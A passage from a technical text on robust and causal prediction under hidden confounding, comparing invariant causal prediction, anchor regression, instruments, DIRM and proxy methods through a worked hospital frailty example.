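An unrelated cause that does not shift meets these conditions, but a mediator fails them because any intervention on X is upstream of it. The enlarged set is still invariant with a mediator, so the conditions are not necessary. This case also shows that an invariant coefficient can differ from the one in the equation for Y. Let Y = X + U + N_Y with U = X + N_U, so that X acts both directly and through U. Then Y = 2X + N_U + N_Y. The set {X} is invariant with coefficient 2, the total effect of X, while the direct effect is 1. The total effect is the right one for prediction as long as the mediator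 keeps working in the same way.

### A hidden confounder

Let U be a patient's frailty, X the number of days spent in bed and Y weakness at discharge, all measured as deviations from an average. Frail patients stay in bed longer, and both frailty and bed rest cause weakness:

X = U + N_X

Y = X + U + N_Y

The true coefficient of X is 1. A regression of Y on X alone has the slope

Cov(X, Y)/Var X = 1 + Var U/(Var U + Var N_X),

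which is 1.5 when all the variances are 1. The extra 0.5 arises because patients who spent a long time in bed also tend to be frail.

In a second hospital, bed rest depends more on factors unrelated to frailty, such as staffing, so N_X has variance 4. Patients are as frail as in the first hospital and the mechanism of Y is the same, but the slope falls to 1.2. In a third hospital, N_X again has variance 1, but frailty varies more, with Var U = 4, and the slope is 1.8. The distribution of Y given its only measured cause therefore differs among all three hospitals, even between the first two, where the distribution of U is the same.

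The reason can be seen in a causal graph that includes a variable E for the environment, with an arrow from E into every variable whose mechanism differs between the first two hospitals. Here that is only X. One path from E to Y is E → X ← U → Y, on which X is a collider. Conditioning on X opens this path, because two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect. For example, a patient who spent ten days more in bed than average has an expected frailty of 5 in the first hospital but 2 in the second, because long stays in the second often have other causes. Knowing the hospital therefore helps predict her frailty, and so Y, even when we already know X.

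Leaving X out does not help, since E also affects Y along the path E → X → Y, and the variance of Y is 6 in the first hospital and 9 in the second. With enough data, invariant causal prediction rejects both {X} and the empty set and reaches no causal conclusion, although X is a cause of Y and nobody intervened on Y.

Measuring more covariates does not necessarily solve the problem either. Borriero and colleagues consider a confounded covariate X that also has a measured cause Z. In the example, X could equal Z + U + N_X. The regression of Y on both covariates is then 1.5X − 0.5Z. Z has a negative coefficient despite having no direct effect on Y, because among patients with equal bed rest, a higher Z implies less frailty. If the variance of N_X rises to 4, the regression becomes 1.2X − 0.2Z. Borriero and colleagues use the general formula for the coefficient of X to show that the distribution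 of Y given X and Z is not invariant.

### Causal prediction and robust prediction

The regression 1.5X and the causal predictor X can now be compared under different shifts. A predictor bX has the error

Y − bX = (2 − b)U + (1 − b)N_X + N_Y,

and therefore the risk

(2 − b)² Var U + (1 − b)² Var N_X + 1.

| Test environment | Slope of a regression fitted there | Risk of 1.5X | Risk of X |
|---|---|---|---|
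| As in training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Var N_X = 4 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Var N_X = 100 | 1.01 | 26.25 | 2 |
| Var U = 4 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 5 |

The causal predictor has the smaller risk exactly when Var N_X is more than three times Var U. Its risk is much smaller under strong interventions on X, but when frailty varies more, the confounded regression is better because X carries information about frailty that the causal predictor does not use.

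The formula also gives the best slope for each kind of shift. If Var N_X can grow without limit while Var U stays at 1, only the causal coefficient, b = 1, keeps the risk bounded. If Var U can grow without limit while Var N_X stays at 1, the causal coefficient has unbounded risk, and only b = 2 keeps the risk bounded, at a constant 2. If both variances can grow without limit, no linear predictor has a bounded worst-case risk.

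This doesn't contradict the result of Christiansen and colleagues that the causal function is worst-case optimal if the possible interventions include one that removes confounding. Their theorem covers interventions on the covariates that leave the distribution of the hidden variable fixed. They add that this restriction can exclude even some interventions on covariates, because when a model with further hidden variables is rewritten in their form, an intervention on a covariate may become an intervention on the hidden variable.

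Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, found the same trade-off in simulations. The causal predictor deteriorated rapidly as the hidden confounder produced more of the variation in Y. Least squares coped better with shifts in the confounder, but its performance declined under interventions on the measured variables. They conclude that robustness and learning a causal model can be different goals. Choosing between the two predictors therefore requires knowing something about what is likely to change. A hospital planning a new policy on bed rest has a reason to prefer X, while one expecting a different mix of patients may do better with 1.5X.

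### Ancestors of the outcome

Hidden confounding can also make invariant causal prediction return a variable that is not a direct cause. Peters and colleagues show this with a small graph, which the following equations reproduce:

X₁ = N₁

X₂ = X₁ + U + N₂

Y = X₂ + U + N_Y

X₂ is the only measured direct cause of Y. The variance of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 4 in another, with everything else unchanged. With unlimited data, the subsets give these results.

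| Subset | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Variance of Y: 7 | Variance of Y: 10 | Rejected |
| {X₁} | Coefficient 1, residual variance 6 | Same | Accepted |
| {X₂} | Coefficient 1.33 | Coefficient 1.17 | Rejected |
| {X₁, X₂} | Coefficients −0.5 and 1.5, residual variance 1.5 | Same | Accepted |

The intersection of the accepted subsets is {X₁}, so the method returns an indirect cause and misses the direct one. The guarantee that it returns only direct causes no longer holds.

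A weaker guarantee holds even with hidden confounders. By Proposition 5 of Peters and colleagues, the output contains only ancestors of Y, meaning its direct or indirect causes. The proposition assumes faithfulness (no accidental cancellations) to a graph that includes the hidden variables and the environment E. Under faithfulness, a subset is invariant exactly when it blocks every path between E and Y. It blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the subset contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it.

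The proof removes variables from an invariant subset S until only ancestors of Y remain:

1. If S contains variables that are not ancestors of Y, pick one, W, that has no other member of S downstream of it.
2. Remove W. A path that does not go through W remains blocked, because removing a variable that is off the path cannot open it.
3. If a path goes through W and both arrows point into W, then W is a collider, and no longer conditioning on it blocks the path.
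4. If an arrow on the path leaves W, follow the path in that direction. It cannot lead along forward arrows all the way to Y, since W is not an ancestor of Y, or to E, which no arrow enters. Somewhere it must reach a collider downstream of W. Neither this collider nor anything downstream of it is in S, so the path is blocked.
5. Repeat until no such variable is left.

Every invariant subset thus contains a smaller invariant subset, possibly empty, that consists only of ancestors. The method returns the intersection of all invariant subsets, so its output can contain only ancestors.

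This protection depends on taking the intersection. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, warn that a Bayesian method that infers which predictors are invariant can select features that are not causes, or discard ones that are, when hidden confounders violate its assumption. The rule of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also lacks the protection, because it picks a single accepted subset.

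Even a correct list of ancestors can be a poor basis for prediction. In the example, X₁ on its own has a risk of 6, compared with 2 for the causal predictor X₂ and 1.5 for the regression on both variables. X₁ is not particularly robust either, since its risk rises to 9 if the variance of N₂ rises to 4, while that of X₂ remains 2. Christiansen and Peters note that hidden causes often lead the method to return the empty set.

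### Weak invariance

The first two hospitals in the frailty example still satisfy weak invariance. In both, Y = X + (U + N_Y), and the error U + N_Y has the same distribution, although it is correlated with X. Weak invariance can be enough to find the causal coefficient.

Peters and colleagues therefore adapt their test so that a subset passes if there are coefficients γ, nonzero only for its members, such that Y − γ·X has the same distribution in every environment. This residual may depend on X. In the example, Var N_X enters the variance of Y − bX only through the term (1 − b)² Var N_X. When Var N_X rises from 1 to 4, the residual variance stays the same only if b = 1. Data from the two hospitals together thus determine the true coefficient, although a regression in either hospital alone gives a wrong slope.

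More generally, if the second environment adds independent noise to the covariates, and this noise varies in every direction, then weak invariance identifies all the causal coefficients. For any kind of environment that is independent of the hidden variable and affects Y only through the covariates, the method again returns only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. The new test is much harder to compute because ordinary regression no longer gives the candidate γ. One has to search for it, which Peters and colleagues call a formidable computational challenge.

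The requirement that U does not shift is essential. The first and third hospitals differ only in Var U, and b = 2 is the only slope for which the residual Y − bX has the same distribution in both. An analyst who relied on weak invariance would correctly accept {X} but give X twice its true coefficient. This mistake is less serious for prediction, because a slope of 2 also protects against further shifts in U. A predictor chosen for stability between two environments is robust to the kind of shift that occurred between them, and it is the causal predictor only if that shift was in X.

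Borriero and colleagues show how the kind of invariance that holds depends on the arrangement of hidden causes. Y is invariant given the enlarged set described above if there are no hidden confounders. When hidden confounders exist, Y is only weakly invariant, and this result requires the hidden causes to enter the equation for Y as a separate additive term. If hidden causes can be mediators as well as confounders, their effect on Y must also be linear. All of these results assume that no environment intervenes on Y or on the hidden variables.

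When outcomes are Gaussian and there are no hidden confounders, Borriero and colleagues test each subset of covariates by fitting a regression in each environment and comparing the covariance matrices of the residuals with Box's M test. With a single outcome, this means comparing residual variances. Several subsets usually pass, so they choose the one with the best average score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra variables.

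The test was tried on simulated data with two outcomes, eight covariates and three hidden variables (two mediators and a common cause of the outcomes). The second environment rescaled the noise in the covariates at random. The procedure recovered the correct set of four covariates in 46 of 50 simulations (92%).

A second simulation added two hidden confounders, and the same test then found the right set in only 18% of the runs. A version based on weak invariance again reached 92%, with a sample size of 1,000, but it needed more information. Borriero and colleagues assumed that the analyst knew which two covariates might be confounded, and they supplied an instrument for each (a variable that affects the covariate and affects Y only through it). Both simulations used one fixed set of coefficients, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would for other models.

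In the frailty example, comparing residual variances would detect no difference between the second and third hospitals. The residual variance of Y given X is 1.8 in both, although the slopes are 1.2 and 1.8. The assumption that hidden variables do not shift excludes this pair of hospitals, but an analyst cannot check this assumption in the data because U is unmeasured.

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue in *Boosted Control Functions* that weaker notions of invariance also fail to ensure generalisation when the mechanism of Y is nonlinear and the data do not determine it. They propose a stronger notion that uses measurements of the variables that cause the shifts.

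### Hidden causes with few values

The results so far no longer hold when the hidden cause itself shifts. Christiansen and Peters allow such shifts if the hidden variable takes only a few values. One of their examples is the fluorescence that plants emit during photosynthesis. This fluorescence depends on how much light the chlorophyll absorbs, but the relation differs between cropland and needleleaf forest, and the vegetation type may be unknown.

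The hidden variable U has to be restricted in some way. If a subset S counted as invariant whenever some U made the distribution of Y given S and U the same across environments, every subset would be invariant. U could take a different value for each data point, so no two points with the same U would exist to compare. Even the empty set would be invariant, so the intersection of all invariant subsets would always be empty.

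If U has only two values, the distribution of Y given X = x is a mixture of two distributions, one for each value of U. Only the mixing proportions may change between environments. Christiansen and Peters assume that each component is a linear regression with Gaussian noise, so the mixture is a switching regression. They call a subset of the measured covariates h-invariant (for "hidden invariance") if the component regressions are the same in every environment. The set of measured direct causes of Y is h-invariant even if the environments arise from interventions on U.

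Their procedure fits a switching regression to each environment for every subset S, and computes a confidence region for the parameters. It accepts S if the regions from all the environments overlap, and returns the intersection of the accepted subsets. The likelihood has no maximum, because one component can pass exactly through a single data point while its variance shrinks to 0, so the procedure either sets a lower limit on the variances or requires them to be equal. The numbering of the components is arbitrary, so the confidence region has to include every relabelling.

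In the limit of large samples in each environment, the output contains only measured direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. The fitted model assumes that U is independent of the covariates, which excludes confounding. Christiansen and Peters therefore simulated data in which U also affects one of the covariates, and found that this made little difference.

Most of the simulations used two causes of Y and one effect of Y as covariates. The rate of false selections stayed within the 5% limit even in small samples, where in some simulations the test wrongly rejected the true set in about half of the data sets. As the samples grew, the procedure tended to find both causes. Whether it found anything depended heavily on how many values U could take. When U was continuous, the procedure mostly returned the empty set.

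Even if the procedure finds the causes and both component regressions, the prediction still depends on the proportion of cases in each state of U. Suppose that X is independent of U and has mean 0, that the noise is the same in both states, and that Y has slope 1 on X in one state and slope 2 in the other. A pooled regression has slope 1.1 if a tenth of the cases are in the second state and 1.9 if nine tenths are. If the proportions at test time could be anything, the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error is 1.5X. Its expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by 0.25 Var X whatever the proportions are, and any other slope does worse in one of the two states.

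## Prediction with hidden confounders: instruments, anchors and proxies

In the frailty example, X is the number of days in bed, Y is weakness at discharge, and hidden frailty U raises both. Two hospitals with equally frail patients were enough to find the true slope, because they differed only in influences on bed rest unrelated to frailty. Recording such an influence makes the slope easier to estimate and lets the analyst choose a compromise between the causal predictor and ordinary regression. Recording something that frailty affects can also help, even when frailty shifts.

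### Instruments

Let A measure how short of staff the ward was during a patient's stay, as a deviation from the average:

X = A + U + N_X

Y = X + U + N_Y

All the terms on the right except X are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary regression has a slope of 1.33, while the true coefficient is 1. The residual of a predictor bX is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)U + (1 − b)N_X + N_Y,

and A drops out only if b = 1. A is an instrument: it affects X, it is independent of the hidden causes of Y, and it affects Y only through X. The usual estimator picks the b that makes the residual uncorrelated with A, which is Cov(A, Y)/Cov(A, X) = 1.

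Peters and colleagues use the environment as A. Their test of weak invariance compares whole distributions of residuals, so it can succeed where the usual estimator fails. For example, the two hospitals with equally frail patients differ in the variance of X but not its mean, so the usual estimator would divide zero by zero.

When several covariates are confounded, the usual estimator for a linear mechanism needs at least as many instruments as covariates, and the instruments must move the covariates in different directions. Gnecco and colleagues note that finding so many valid instruments is often infeasible. The assumption that A affects Y only through X is also hard to check. If understaffing also weakened patients directly, with a coefficient of 0.5, the estimate would be 1.5, and the error could not be detected from the data.

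Borriero and colleagues illustrate the use of instruments with measurements of 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in cells. They looked for the causes of P38 and Erk in two experimental conditions. Their test for the case without hidden confounders selected Jnk, PKC and Akt (p = 0.60). When they removed Jnk from the data, which probably confounds the effect of PKC on P38, the test rejected PKC and Akt. A test of weak invariance that used four other molecules as instruments for PKC accepted the pair (p = 0.55). Borriero and colleagues defend these instruments because they predict PKC well, but that does not show that the instruments affect P38 only through PKC.

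### The causal Dantzig

Searching for coefficients that equalise whole distributions is slow. In 2019 Dominik Rothenhäusler, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a faster method, the causal Dantzig, which requires only that the average product of covariate and residual, E[X(Y − bX)], be equal in all environments.

Take the original frailty model without A. In the baseline hospital, Var X = 2 and Cov(X, Y) = 3. In the hospital where Var N_X = 4, the values are 5 and 6. The condition is therefore

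3 − 2b = 6 − 5b,

so b = 1. At this value both sides equal 1, which is the covariance between bed rest and the frailty in the error term. Ordinary regression goes wrong because it forces this covariance to be 0.

The solution comes from a formula and needs no search, but Borriero and colleagues point out that it requires the environments to differ by additive perturbations. The covariance between X and the error must not change, and even a good experiment can change it. Suppose the second source of data is a trial that assigns bed rest at random, with variance 5. Then Cov(X, Y) = 5, and the condition 3 − 2b = 5 − 5b gives b = 0.67, although a regression on the trial data alone would give the true slope of 1. The test of weak invariance accepts the true slope here, but it also accepts 0.33.

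The causal Dantzig, like the test of weak invariance, gives the wrong answer when frailty shifts. If Var U = 4 in the second hospital, the condition 3 − 2b = 9 − 5b gives b = 2. An analyst with data from all three hospitals would at least see a problem, because no b satisfies both equations.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, turns the instrumental condition into a penalty. An anchor is a measured variable that nothing else in the model affects. Unlike an instrument, it may act on the hidden variables and on Y directly. The method splits the residual Y − bX into the part that a linear regression on A can predict and the remainder, and minimises

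E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(part predictable from A)²].

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches a predictor whose residual is uncorrelated with A, as in instrumental-variable regression. If several predictors have this property, the solution approaches the most accurate of them.

In the example with understaffing, the part predictable from A is (1 − b)A, so the objective is

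γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

and its minimum is at b = 1 + 1/(γ + 2). The slope falls from 1.33 at γ = 1 to 1.08 at γ = 10, and approaches 1 as γ increases.

This expression is also the risk of bX in an environment where the variance of A is γ. Minimising it is therefore the same as minimising the worst-case risk over all environments in which the mean square of A is at most γ. The general result has the same form. In a linear model, let MA be the vector of amounts that the anchors add to the equations for X, Y and the hidden variables. Anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk over all environments that replace MA by some other vector v, independent of the noise, with

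E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The symbol ≼ means that for every weighted sum of the components, the mean square under v is at most γ times the mean square in training. The shift can therefore only go in directions the anchors moved the system in training, and it can be at most √γ times as large.

| Predictor | Risk if Var A = 1 (training) | Risk if Var A = 10 | Risk if Var A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 2.67 | 12.67 |
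| γ = 10 | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2.54 |
| γ → ∞ (instrumental variables) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The predictor for γ = 10 beats the causal one until the variance of A exceeds 22. Someone who can roughly bound future shifts therefore has little reason to use the causal slope.

Which shifts the method protects against depends on which variable the anchor acts on. Suppose A is the patient's age and acts on frailty instead of bed rest, so that U = A + N_U and X = U + N_X. The residual then contains (2 − b)A, so a large γ pushes b towards 2. This slope protects against shifts in frailty, such as those at a hospital with older patients.

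A direct effect of the anchors on Y is also harmless for prediction if it is a combination of their effects on the covariates, because the covariates can then account for it. Gnecco and colleagues state this condition, called projectability. It fails, for example, if two anchors move a single covariate equally but only one of them also affects Y directly. No slope on the covariate then removes both anchors from the residual, and large shifts in the anchors can make the risk of any linear predictor arbitrarily large.

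### Nonlinear mechanisms with too few instruments

Gnecco and colleagues extend this approach to nonlinear mechanisms. In their model, X = MA + V and Y = f(X) + ε, where V and ε may share hidden causes and only the distribution of A can shift. The analyst measures A during training but not at test time. There may be fewer instruments than covariates, in which case the data may not determine f.

An adaptation of one of their examples shows that prediction does not need f. Let X₁ be days in bed and X₂ days on a catheter, and suppose that understaffing prolongs both equally:

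X₁ = A + U

X₂ = A + N₂

Y = X₁ + U + N_Y

The difference X₁ − X₂ = U − N₂ does not depend on staffing, but it contains information about frailty. A linear predictor whose two coefficients sum to 1 has a residual that does not depend on A, and the most accurate such predictor is 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂. Its risk is 1.5 however much A varies, compared with 2 for the causal predictor X₁. Ordinary regression has a risk of 1.33 in training, but 12.33 if the variance of A rises to 100. So when the shifts leave some combination of the covariates unchanged, the causal predictor is not the most accurate robust predictor.

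For nonlinear f, the procedure is:

1. Regress X on A to estimate M, and compute V = X − MA.
2. Regress Y on X and V together, as a sum f(X) + h(V). The term h(V) is the part of the error that V predicts.
3. Find the combinations of the covariates that A does not move.
4. Predict h(V) from those combinations alone, and add the result to f(X).

The sum is the boosted control function. Step 2 may allow more than one valid split, but under the conditions below they all give the same function. If A moves the covariates in every direction, step 3 adds nothing and the sum is f.

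The boosted control function is identifiable if f and h are differentiable and the values of A and V fill a region without gaps. If A is a category, such as a hospital, h must be linear, and enough pairs of hospitals must have overlapping ranges of X. The function minimises the worst-case risk if the possible shifts in A are strong enough to remove all information about V except what the untouched combinations contain. The training data must also determine the function's values wherever the test data may fall, as in the theorem of Christiansen and colleagues about values outside the training range.

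Earlier methods check only that the residual is independent of A, or has mean 0 given A, in the training data. An example by Gnecco and colleagues shows why this is not enough. Let X = A + V and Y = V + W, where V and W are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and A is either −1 or 1 in training. The sign of X then equals A, so a flexible predictor can subtract A and recover V exactly. Its residual is W, which is independent of A. If A is 3 at test time, the sign of X no longer equals A. If the predictor stays constant outside the training range of X, its risk is 1.67, compared with 0.33 in training. Always predicting 0 has a risk of 0.67 in both cases. Gnecco and colleagues therefore call a function invariant only if its residual has the same distribution under every permitted shift, including shifts that did not occur in training.

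In their simulations with 10 covariates, the error of the boosted control function stayed roughly constant when the exogenous variables varied ten times as strongly as in training. They also predicted house prices for 20,640 small areas of California, training on some regions and testing on others, with latitude and longitude as the exogenous variables. The method clearly beat ordinary regression in three of the geographical splits and did about as well in the others. The theory does not cover cases where the outcome affects some of the covariates, as with the laboratory reading in the running example.

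### Matching gradients

Bellot and van der Schaar require environment labels but no measured anchor. Their method, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), applies a linear predictor with coefficients β to features φ(X), which a neural network can learn. It minimises

average over e of Rₑ + λ · variance over e of ∇_β Rₑ,

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e and ∇_β Rₑ is its gradient with respect to β. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. A large λ forces the gradients to be equal, but not zero.

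For a linear predictor bX, the gradient of the squared loss is −2E[X(Y − bX)], so requiring equal gradients across environments is the same as imposing the causal Dantzig's condition. Ordinary training makes the average gradient zero, which it can do under hidden confounding only by using the confounded correlation. In a simulation with true coefficients (0, 1), ordinary training returned (0.91, −1.02), while requiring equal gradients gave (0.01, 0.95). Risk extrapolation (REx), which encourages equal losses, gave (0.14, 0.62).

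Bellot and van der Schaar connect their objective to the worst-case risk over affine combinations of the training environments, which are weighted sums whose weights add up to 1 and are each at least −η. When η = 0, these are ordinary mixtures. Negative weights extrapolate by exaggerating the differences between environments.

In the frailty example, weighting the hospital where Var N_X = 4 by α and the baseline hospital by 1 − α gives every linear predictor the same risk as in a hospital where Var N_X = 1 + 3α. For η = 2, α can be at most 3, so the set extends to Var N_X = 10. The variance of frailty is the same in both hospitals, so no choice of α changes it. If frailty had differed between them, DIRM would have protected against shifts in frailty. DIRM can therefore protect against changes in hidden variables, or even in Y, but only the kinds of changes that already occur between training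 environments.

DIRM has a looser guarantee than anchor regression, whose objective equals the worst-case risk in linear models. Bellot and van der Schaar prove an upper bound on the worst-case risk, consisting of the average risk plus two terms that increase with η. One term depends on the largest difference in gradients over all permitted values of β, whereas DIRM penalises only the variance at the current β. The other depends on how much the mean square of Y differs between environments, and no predictor can reduce it.

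DIRM was tested on chest X-rays in a setting that required a long extrapolation. In the two training environments, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases came from an American collection and the rest from a hospital in Guangzhou. In the test data, only 10% were American, a share that can be obtained from the training environments only by giving the first a weight of −7 and the second a weight of 8. DIRM classified 63.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing, but on the training distribution its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 91.6% for ordinary training. In heart failure data where the patients' age was deliberately hidden, accuracy in new studies was 77.6% with DIRM and 75.4% with ordinary training.

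### Predicting a whole distribution

Doctors may want to know how uncertain a prediction is, not just its mean. Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, show that invariance is harder to achieve when predicting a full distribution than when predicting a mean. They consider Y = μ(X) + σ(X)ε, where ε may be confounded with X. The causal forecast for X = x is the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x. They evaluate forecasts with strictly proper scoring rules, which assign a loss to each pair of forecast and outcome so that only the true distribution has the lowest expected loss.

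The causal function keeps the same squared-error risk under interventions on X if σ is constant, but Henzi and colleagues prove that causal forecasts do not, in general, keep the same risk. Suppose that ε is Gaussian, one covariate determines μ, a different one determines σ, and both functions take every possible value. Then no strictly proper scoring rule gives the causal forecast the same risk under all interventions on X. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the expected loss of the causal forecast is a constant plus the mean of log σ(X), so an intervention that makes outcomes more variable worsens the score even though the forecast is still correct.

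Invariance is possible for a smaller set of interventions. If σ(X) = exp(c·X), the logarithmic score of the causal forecast stays the same under any intervention on the covariates that leaves the mean of c·X unchanged, even if their variances change. Henzi and colleagues build a method on this result. As García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe it, the method minimises the average score plus a penalty on the score's variance across environments. A user therefore has to decide which changes in uncertainty to rule out, a choice that doesn't arise when predicting a mean with constant noise.

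### Proxies for the confounder

Anchors and environments protect against shifts in frailty only if frailty already shifted with them in training. A proxy is a measured variable that the confounder affects, so it provides information about frailty itself. Let W = U + N_W be a measurement of grip strength on admission, scaled so that high values mean weakness. In the original frailty model, with all variances equal to 1, the regression of Y on X and W is 1.33X + 0.33W. If W is measured more precisely (Var N_W = 0.1), the regression is 1.08X + 0.83W.

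| Predictor | Risk in training | Risk if Var U = 4 | Risk if Var N_X = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5X (ordinary regression) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 26.25 |
| X (causal predictor) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| X and the noisy proxy | 1.33 | 1.67 | 12.33 |
| X and the precise proxy | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.77 |

The predictor with the precise proxy beats both predictors without a proxy in all three conditions, even though W has no effect on Y. As the measurement error shrinks, W approaches U, and the pair (X, W) approaches an invariant set. With the noisy proxy, the regression still relies on X for information about frailty, so a large change in the causes of bed rest still increases its error.

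Other proxy methods correct for the shift explicitly. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that when only the distribution of U shifts, the joint distribution of X and Y given U stays the same. If U has a few values u, then in the test environment

P_test(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) P_test(u | X).

The first factor is the same as in training. The second follows by Bayes' rule from P(X | u), which is also unchanged, and the new proportions P_test(u), which come from the proxy.

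Suppose 80% of frail patients and 20% of other patients fail a grip test. If 32% of patients fail in the training hospital, 20% of its patients are frail, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If 50% fail in a new hospital, half of its patients are frail. The analyst can then reweight the predictions for frail and other patients without knowing outcomes from the new hospital.

The calculation works only if frail and other patients fail the test at different rates. In general, different distributions of the confounder must produce different distributions of the proxy, a requirement called completeness. A test with two results therefore cannot determine the proportions of three levels of frailty. The proxy must also respond to frailty in the same way everywhere and be independent of X and Y given U. If nobody has measured frailty, the failure rates of 80% and 20% are unknown too, and estimating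 them usually requires another proxy or other restrictions on the model.

Overlap is also needed, meaning that every level of frailty in the new hospital must occur in the training data. Otherwise P(Y | X, u) is unknown for some patients. Alabdulmohsin et al. and Tsai et al. build on earlier proxy methods and treat adaptation to such shifts as a problem of identifying causal effects. Prashant et al., who also assume overlap, use a mixture of experts, which averages the predictions of several models with weights that depend on the case.

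Reddy and colleagues argue that when confounders shift, predictors should learn relations specific to each environment. They suggest using summaries of X, such as its mean and quantiles in each hospital, as information about the confounder. An unusually long average stay in bed may mean that a hospital has frail patients, but it may also mean that the hospital is short of staff, which would call for the opposite correction. The summaries therefore help only if the confounder causes most of the differences between hospitals.

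Every method in this section needs measured covariates that are either the inputs to the mechanism for Y or informative proxies for them. An instrument works because the table has a column X for days in bed, so we can compute the residual Y − bX. An anchor that adds two days to every stay adds 2 to each entry in that column, so γ can limit the size of the shift. If the hospital kept only photographs of its wards, the same two days would change thousands of pixels in ways that vary from picture to picture. There would be no coefficient b to estimate, and a limit on the change in pixel values would not imply any particular limit on the change in bed rest.

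## Data that are an unknown function of latent variables

In their 2021 paper on online learning and out-of-distribution generalisation, Rosenfeld and colleagues write that existing guarantees based on causal structure assume "full or partial observation of the covariates", citing Peters and colleagues and Christiansen and colleagues as examples. These guarantees therefore do not apply when the data are a complex function of latent variables. In their earlier paper on invariant risk minimisation, Rosenfeld and colleagues note that researchers had already proposed several training objectives for such data, but with few formal guarantees.

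This problem differs from that of a missing cause, because a photograph may contain all the information there is about every cause of Y.

### The running example after mixing

In the running example, an exposure X₁ causes an illness of severity Y, which affects a laboratory reading X₂ = aY + N₂. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are now latent, and that the analyst has only Y, the environment label and the two columns

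W₁ = X₁ + X₂

W₂ = X₁ − X₂

W₁ and W₂ could be two channels of a sensor that responds to both X₁ and X₂. The mixing loses no information, since X₁ = (W₁ + W₂)/2 and X₂ = (W₁ − W₂)/2, but the analyst does not know these formulas. The two environments are the same ones in which invariant causal prediction found X₁ when X₁ was observed. The first has a = 1 and Var X₁ = 1, and the second has a = 2 and Var X₁ = 4. With unlimited data, the regressions of Y now give the following results.

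| Predictors | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Variance of Y: 2 | Variance of Y: 5 | No |
| {W₁} | Coefficient 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Coefficient 0.34, residual variance 0.22 | No |
| {W₂} | Coefficient −0.5, residual variance 1.5 | Coefficient −0.67, residual variance 1 | No |
| {W₁, W₂} | Coefficients 0.5 and 0, residual variance 0.5 | Coefficients 0.3 and −0.1, residual variance 0.2 | No |
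| (W₁ + W₂)/2 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |

Invariant causal prediction rejects all four subsets and reaches no conclusion, although nobody intervened on Y. The invariant predictor in the last row is not a subset of the columns, so the method never tests it. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the same explanation for a general transformation. Every observed column depends on both X₁ and X₂, so no subset contains information about X₁ alone. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes three simulated problems in which a random rotation scrambles the variables, and leaves invariant causal prediction out of the comparison for this reason.

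When the data are an unknown function of latent variables, a method has to search over functions of the columns instead of subsets of them. This is a much larger search, because two columns have only four subsets but infinitely many linear combinations, and for an image the right function is probably nonlinear. The method also loses the protection against false discoveries that came from intersecting all the accepted subsets, because there is no obvious way to intersect accepted functions.

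### A unique predictor but no unique latent variables

Bing and colleagues ask whether invariance can recover the latent variables themselves. In their set-up, latent variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) follow a structural causal model with additive noise, and the outcome is Y = m(Z) + ε, with m again the mechanism of Y. The analyst measures Y directly but observes Z only through the data X = f(Z), which can have many more dimensions than Z. Bing and colleagues assume that:

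- The mixing function f is injective, which means that two different values of Z never produce the same X.
- f is the same in every environment.
- Y is not a direct cause of any latent variable.
- The environments result from do-interventions on latent variables, never on Y.

They count the latent variables as identified if the analyst can recover them up to order and scale.

Lemma 2 of Bing and colleagues extends to latent variables their proof that the causal predictor alone minimises the worst-case risk over do-interventions on all the covariates. If an intervention sets Z to z, a predictor g that sees only X has the risk

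(m(z) − g(f(z)))² + Var ε.

The cross term vanishes as before. The first term is 0 for all z only if g(f(z)) = m(z), so g has to undo the mixing and then apply the mechanism:

g = m ∘ f⁻¹.

This composed predictor is the unique solution for all values of X that f can produce. In the mixed example, it is (W₁ + W₂)/2. The lemma does not restrict the prediction for an image that no setting of the latent variables could generate.

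One might hope that finding the composed predictor would also reveal f⁻¹, and with it the latent variables. Theorem 1 of Bing and colleagues shows that it does not, and the proof takes one line. For any invertible map Ψ from the latent space to itself,

m ∘ f⁻¹ = (m ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ f⁻¹).

A model that computes Ψ(f⁻¹(X)) as its representation and then applies m ∘ Ψ⁻¹ makes the same predictions as one that recovers the true latent variables, so the two have equal risk in every environment, even if there are infinitely many. In the mixed example, Ψ can be the mixing itself. The representation then consists of W₁ and W₂, which the final step averages, and comparing risks cannot show that X₁ and X₂ are the true latent variables. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the same identity to simplify training. Because Ψ is arbitrary, they can fix the final step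 in advance and learn only the representation.

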